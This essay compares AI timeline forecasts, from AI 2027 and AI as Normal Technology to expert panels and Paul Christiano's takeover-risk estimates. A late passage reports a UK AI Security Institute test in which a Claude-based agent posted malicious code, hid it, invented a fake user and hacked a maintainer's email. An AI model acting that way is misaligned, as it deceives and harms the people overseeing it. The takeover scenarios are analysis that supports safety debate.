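When Anthropic paused its general releases, people who followed AI closely still disagreed by decades about when it would match human workers. Much of the argument refers back to two long essays from April 2025. "AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within three years. "AI as Normal Technology", by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so.

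### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing against a Chinese rival. AI takes over much of the company's coding in early 2026, and China's government combines the country's AI projects that summer. In 2027 OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster. Such systems speed up AI research until superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. In one of the two endings, AIs that nobody can control wipe out humanity.

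AI 2027's models made 2027 one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder, but the distribution had a long tail, as Legg's did, and 2027 was never the forecasters' median. Three forecasts published with the story put the median at 2028, 2030 and 2033, and two of them extended past 2050. The forecasts also assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow down. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer to AI 2027's forecast page that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

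During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can do moved from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Irish Examiner (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*) that many others had also pushed their dates back as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that Kokotajlo and Lifland then brought their dates forward again in early 2026 because of rapid progress at Anthropic.

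By summer 2026, the forecasters judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the story (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). They thought the early-2026 chapter on automated coding had been mostly accurate. The next chapter was less accurate, since China hadn't consolidated its projects and the leading American companies weren't as secure as OpenBrain was supposed to be.

The same update describes a simple way to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give it up for coding. The method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters take uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would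 then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is spring 2028.

The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in a survey. The automated coder is nine months away if that figure is combined with the doubling time of three and a half months that the forecasters drew from the same surveys. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, taken from a METR study, is 1.04, which gives about 44 months with his doubling time. The same method can therefore give spring 2027 or spring 2030. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks AI can finish, gave him nearly the same date. But he guessed the inputs to all three, so they are less independent than they look.

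### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because an invention affects society only when people use it. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, since owners first had to rearrange their buildings and work. Even if an AI can do an accountant's job in a test, firms, auditors and courts still have to come to trust it.

In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", that people will still have work, and that society is on track to deal with catastrophic risks, though it has more to do. He concludes that policymakers should improve resilience and promote the spread of AI. Resilience here means society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever the cause. For example, fixing software flaws quickly helps against both human and AI hackers.

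*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome but gives no probabilities. This leaves a gap in the case for patience, because someone who thinks slow change is most likely may still see a 10% chance of much faster change. Narayanan and Kapoor address this indirectly, arguing that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

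Narayanan and Kapoor have since regretted the word "normal" a little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they never meant to trivialise the work of adapting, and that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. They add that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. This is close to Hanson's advice to wait for concrete problems, but Narayanan and Kapoor want people to build the capacity to respond before those problems appear.

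### What the two groups agreed on in writing

In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November the two groups, brought together by the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk.

They first agreed to define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, they all expect AI to behave more or less like a normal technology, because automating part of a job leaves the rest as a bottleneck. If coding takes 40% of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes 60% as long, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. At 90% the speed-up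 is tenfold, and the human bottleneck disappears only when AI does everything. AI 2027 adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before that point, and the arithmetic supports this.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, "things would not be normal at all". But they don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they believe it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit the pace of development. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

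All the authors thought AI might match or beat experts on every major existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website in 2029. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely".

Their agreement on precautions is more surprising, given how far apart their timelines are. Both groups say that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and governments that can track the technology themselves. They also agree that a rapid rise in AI's abilities inside a company, kept secret from outsiders, would be dangerous.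 Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, but if they are right, a disclosure rule would take little effort to follow.

### The forecasts of 2026

The widest gap among recent forecasts is between a large panel that expects AGI around mid-century and a well-known researcher who thinks superintelligence could be a year away.

The panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI must also be on sale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen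 before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

Multiplying by the 80% to account for the condition gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the experts' even-odds year in the late 2050s. The panel was also asked when more than half of its own members would agree that such AI exists, rather than when it would exist, so its dates include the time people take to change their minds. Readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the Institute had already revised an earlier report over an error involving this kind of framing.

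In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and the public a much narrower question. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part, and that the two groups had similar views of AI's present abilities. The researchers used the answers in an economic model, which gave a median American growth rate for 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. At 17.1%, the economy would double in less than four and a half years, close to the pace Christiano once used to define a slow takeoff.

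Anthropic's staff see unreleased models and may know something the public doesn't. They also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI would advance quickly, and many of them will profit if it does.

Christiano is now much more worried than his old definition might suggest. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as describing a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip".

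A week later, Christiano gave shorter-term estimates in a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk of AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one-third at the current pace, and thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Multiplying one-third by one-half gives about 17%, which is roughly consistent with his takeover estimates. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

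### How much of the spread is about definitions

The forecasts concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | about a one-third chance within a year | yes |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 | not stated |
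| American adults, August 2026 | the same | 39% expect it by 2030 | not stated |
| One of the AI 2027 forecasters, mid-2026 | a company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | yes |
| Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, November 2025 | AI does virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply | medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | not stated |
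| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals in every desk occupation | median of 2047, if before 2100 | no |
| Experts, spring 2026 | the same | median of 2050, if before 2100 | no |

The 91% is a share of people rather than a probability, and all of those people might be only 60% sure. It also doesn't conflict with the experts' 2050, because a Nobel-level discovery takes one outstanding ability, while the panel's question requires AI to do well in every desk occupation. Suppose there are 200 of these and AI has a 99% chance of being good enough at each by a certain year. If the chances were independent, there would be only a 13% chance of its being good enough at all of them by then. They aren't independent, since progress in one occupation usually helps in others, but requiring AI to do well in every occupation still makes the date later.

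The last column explains some of the remaining disagreement. In their 2026 update, the AI 2027 forecasters admitted that they hadn't been clear about whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if AI development continued at full speed. They settled on the full-speed forecast. A panellist who expects a treaty to delay AI by ten years could agree with them completely about the technology and still give a date ten years later.

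But differing definitions don't explain the whole gap, and in one case they make it look smaller than it is. Strong AGI has to match the best humans at virtually everything, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks. Yet Kokotajlo expected it about twenty years before the median expert expected the easier achievement. Christiano gives a one-third chance of something harder still by November 2027, while the panel's answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI, under the panel's definition, by 2039. These people also disagree about how fast AI is improving and what could stop it.

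FutureSearch tried to compare forecasters on a single definition, but conceded that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that some of them used it.

### Whether evidence narrows the gap

Some of the slower forecasts have already proved too slow. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030. If the figure doubles every six months from the May result, it will pass eight hours around January 2027.

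Yet the panel's broader views barely changed. In mid-2025, the Institute had asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters who underestimate a trend over a few months haven't necessarily underestimated its eventual effects, but the error ought to make them less sure of their long-term forecasts.

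The joint essay's prediction about scientific discovery has also fared badly. Both groups expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November 2026, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano gave this as one reason he had changed his mind. The results count against both groups, but more against Narayanan and Kapoor, since the AI 2027 group had thought much faster progress plausible.

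Mathematics is also where their argument is weakest. A computer can check a proof, so mathematicians don't have to trust the system that wrote it or rebuild an institution around it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the economy is the better test. Even a critic who wants emergency measures, discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, concludes that the economic picture so far fits a normal general-purpose technology. Narayanan himself reportedly named a clearer test. According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell agents that act for their users, so the dispute is now over whether those agents work well enough to meet that test.

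The most careful attempt to find evidence that would settle such arguments was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after AI specialists and generalist forecasters in its 2022 tournament had disagreed widely about the danger from AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes 22 participants, some worried about the risk to humanity over the next century and others sceptical. The two groups' views moved little towards each other. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers in its subtitle to the "limits" of the method.

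A single test does little to settle the disagreement. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 30% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and they agree to watch whether AI gains a certain dangerous ability by 2030. The worried person gives this a 50% chance, and would raise their risk estimate to 36% if it happened and lower it to 24% if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 4% or to about 0.7%. If AI does gain the ability, both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 29 percentage points to 32. People who start this far apart can respond sensibly to the same evidence for years and still give opposite advice.

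They may also draw different lessons from an event that both find alarming. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. According to Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, when human maintainers got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, invented a user to argue its side, and hacked a maintainer's email. Christiano sees this as a result of training that rewards high scores instead of real help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already signed a statement that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways tests don't detect, and that people should limit what they let such systems do. The incident supports that advice, but it doesn't show whether such limits will hold for a far more capable system, which the two camps disagree about.

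### What each camp asks of developers

Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of developers is in the joint essay: publish safety measures, give auditors access, protect independent researchers, and keep AI away from critical controls. They don't want companies or governments to hold the technology back. The Knight essay on emergency measures argues that society can become more resilient without restrictions on what companies release. It also concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. This weakens the plan, which relies on defences that nobody has yet agreed to fund.

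Whether restrictions are worthwhile depends more on the size of the risk than on the date. By the same kind of calculation as for early safety work, restrictions that do 2 units of harm and halve the chance of a 100-unit catastrophe are worthwhile only if the risk is above 4%. That threshold is well below Christiano's 10% and well above a sceptic's 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that restrictions can increase the danger, in which case no level of risk would justify them.

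Kokotajlo's group now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its second scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026, proposes doing so by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls it the least bad plan he knows of. Even with the slowdown, he thinks economic output might double every year, which would startle most economists. A delay to 2040 would give safety researchers about fourteen years, enough for precautions with long lead times, but if the agreement broke down halfway, the race could restart with better computers.

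Christiano thinks developers should take a smaller step sooner, by immediately halting improvements to their training algorithms until they can keep those algorithms from being stolen. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. A company nine months ahead of its nearest rival could pause for six months to work on safety and still be ahead. If the rival stole its methods first, the same pause would put the company six months behind. Christiano therefore thinks security has to come before any later slowdown. He expects the security fixes to take months, possibly six to twelve.

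Anthropic's November pause on releases doesn't meet this request, and MIRI's call for governments to step in goes beyond it. Christiano admits that even his own proposal isn't widely supported. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he didn't say who at those companies agrees.
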